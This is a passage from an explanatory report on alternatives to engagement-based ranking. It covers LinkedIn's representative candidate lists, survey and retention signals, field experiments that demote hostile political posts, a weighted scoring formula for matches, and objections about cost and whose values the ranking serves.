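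In 2018, LinkedIn spent three weeks testing a ranking designed to make lists of candidates representative. The test covered hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the new ranking. The share of searches with a representative list rose from 33% to 95%. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and received about as many positive replies, so LinkedIn extended the new ranking to all recruiters. The change may have had so little effect on messages and replies because a large search can return many candidates with similar scores.

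However, equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. Geyik and colleagues report total messages without separate figures for women and men, and they don't report hires. If recruiters contacted 12% of the men they saw and 9% of the women, a representative list would still give men a third more messages per person shown. A list whose gender mix matches that of the qualified candidates also inherits any bias in the recruiter's criteria, such as a demand for ten years of unbroken employment.

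The result also depends on how far down the list recruiters read. If women are 20% of the qualified candidates, LinkedIn's rule guarantees a woman in the top five results but not in the top four, so a recruiter who opens only the first four profiles may see no women. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) found, in data from a résumé search engine, that a ranking was more likely to count as fair the more results a user was assumed to read.

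### Surveys, quality ratings and retention

Platforms can also keep ranking by predicted behaviour but choose behaviour that better reflects what people value. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from published and leaked company tests and from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms. It discusses three alternatives to clicks: ratings of an item's quality, survey questions about particular posts, and retention, which measures whether people choose to come back.

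Retention has a good theoretical basis. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people stay in a feed partly on impulse but decide deliberately whether to open it. The difficulty is that a change can take months to affect whether people return, and most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, list three cases in which early results pointed the wrong way:

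| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality ratings from the ranking for a test group | More activity after 1 month | Less activity after 2 years |
| YouTube lowered "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time up after 3 months |
| Facebook sent only the notifications it judged relevant | Less time spent at first | More time spent after 1 year |

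A company that decided after two weeks would probably have got all three wrong. But such reversals are uncommon. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the two-week and two-month decisions agreed 95% of the time. Workshop participants told Sigerson and colleagues that the published literature overstates how common reversals are because they make interesting reading, though the participants considered reversals more likely when a change concerns the quality of content.

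Companies can also look for early behaviour that predicts retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring a subject in depth were among the best predictors, while large amounts of shallow browsing were often misleading. This evidence is observational, so people who saved items might have returned anyway.

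Platforms can survey a small random sample of users about posts, then train a model to predict how any user would answer about any post. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But the predictions can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means its model accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers.

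Facebook now ranks its short videos, called Reels, using a survey that asks users "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that this improved engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to Social Media Today, Meta says its recommendations now match users' true interests more than 70% of the time, up from 48.3%. The question misses one of the main reasons to distrust watch time, because a video can match someone's interests perfectly and still keep them up too late.

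None of these signals measures welfare fully. High retention, for example, would not reveal the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among TikTok users. Platforms have found it much easier to reduce a specific bad experience than to improve people's lives in general. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could cut unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but could hardly improve their general well-being.

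### Less hostile feeds

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 US users of X in the summer before the 2024 election to test whether a less hostile feed changes how people feel about political opponents. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, appeared in its final version in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

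Each participant installed a browser add-on that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, the add-on altered treated participants' feeds for seven days. In one experiment it moved flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra ones.

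Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they were reading, but this effect had disappeared by the post-experiment survey. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been fitting their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

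A week is too short to show whether such effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a similar trial for six months with 9,386 US users of Facebook, Reddit and X. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, three of which won a competition among researchers:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
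- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both parties to value.
- The last added news from 95 outlets across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. That would reverse roughly two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. Only the alternative that moved outrage down and the one that added news had statistically significant effects individually. The researchers tested ten outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The similar result on X makes a false positive less likely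 here.

People became warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes.

Both trials changed only what people saw in a desktop browser. Most social media use happens on phones, so the effects of changing a whole platform could be larger. Like the 2020 Meta experiments, they couldn't show how writers would adapt to a new ranking.

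### A combined objective

Each of these trials changed one part of the ranking. An operator that wanted to account for everything at once could rank matches by a single formula:

score = V − a × H − b × T − c × C, for lawful matches only

V is the predicted value to the people in the match, H the expected harm to them, T the expected harm to third parties, and C the value of the chances that the match takes from other users. All four must be in the same unit, such as dollars. Surveys and retention are attempts to measure V better. The experiment on the platform X ranked hostile posts lower, much as a large H or T would.

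The weight a sets how much harm to users the operator will accept for a given benefit. At a = 1, a dollar of expected harm cancels a dollar of value, while at a = 0.5 it takes two dollars of harm. The weight b sets how much outsiders count compared with customers, and c sets how much one user must give up for another. Leaving a harm out of the formula has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

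The weekend let was worth $300 in total to the guests and host and cost the neighbours $400. Suppose a quieter flat would be worth $220 and cost its neighbours $20. If b is 0, the noisy flat ranks first. The quieter flat overtakes it once b passes 0.21. Above 0.75, the noisy flat's score is negative, so the platform should not recommend it even if nothing else is available. An operator that sets b at 0.1 still ranks the noisy flat first, because it counts each dollar of cost to the neighbours as ten cents.

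A very large penalty for illegality can't fully replace a restriction to lawful matches, because the software is rarely certain whether a flat is unlicensed and has to multiply the penalty by the probability that it is. Suppose an unlicensed let is worth $5,000 to the guests and host. The penalty must exceed $5,000 to rule it out. A lawful flat with an estimated 2% probability of being unlicensed would then lose more than $100, enough to eliminate a stay worth $90. If the operator lowers the penalty enough to keep the lawful flat, the software will also accept the unlicensed one. A constraint can instead remove every flat whose probability of being unlicensed is above a cut-off, whatever the stay is worth, without penalising the others. The operator still has to choose the cut-off, and some mistakes will remain.

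Some constraints apply to a whole set of matches, since no single match can break them on its own. LinkedIn sets a minimum for each gender in a list, and Meta's Variance Reduction System has targets for an ad's whole audience. CoupLink's limit of 1.5 expected dates also applies to a set of matches, and it replaces a weight on C.

### The cost in use and revenue

Operators may object that users will spend less time on a platform that stops maximizing engagement, and the experiment on X gives this some support. An early version of the paper found no significant change in use, but in the final version people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog reports that they responded slightly more often to the posts they saw.

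The six-month trial found smaller and more mixed losses in use. On average, the alternatives cut daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but raised it by 19 seconds on X. Four of the five appeared to raise use of X, and the exception chose posts for their appeal to both parties. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best one even for its own business. The longer trial may have given people time to adjust, as YouTube's viewers did, but the two trials changed different things, so comparing them can't show whether it did.

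The evidence from companies is probably too favorable, because companies have more reason to publish changes that succeeded. It also mostly measures activity rather than revenue.

How much a company loses by reducing a harm probably depends on the harm. Clickbait and irrelevant notifications eventually drive people away, so reducing them benefits the company in the long run. Facebook's year-long test suggests that sending fewer notifications can even increase use. This conflicts with the 2020 Meta presentation cited in the New Mexico case, but the test filtered out irrelevant notifications, while the presentation concerned silencing all of them at night. But removing a fraudulent advertiser who pays well can cost the platform money indefinitely.

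### Whose values the ranking serves

The other objection is that these systems replace what users want with what designers think is good for them. This has some force against the political trials. Participants had agreed to an experiment, but a platform could make the same changes without telling anyone, and most people would not notice. The attitudes that counted against a post on X included opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of politicized facts. Some people have good reasons to oppose a compromise, and a language model's classification of a post as biased is open to dispute. Requiring four of the eight attitudes protects a post that only rejects compromise, but researchers also chose that threshold.

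The objection still partly applies to surveys, because the designer chooses the question. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

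Defenders of the new rankings can argue that the old ones also reflect someone's values, since X's staff decided how much a reply to a post should count. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ranking by engagement is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular replacement.

*The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. But few people change their settings, so whoever sets the default decides for most people, however many options they have. When Meta let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

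The objection is much weaker when a match harms somebody else. A user's preferences don't settle whether a landlord may reject a tenant because of race, or whether neighbours may be kept awake. But users' own considered judgement should carry the most weight on which posts they like to see. To test a new feed against that judgement, researchers could tell participants at the end of a trial exactly what had changed, let them use both versions for a week, and ask which one they want to keep.
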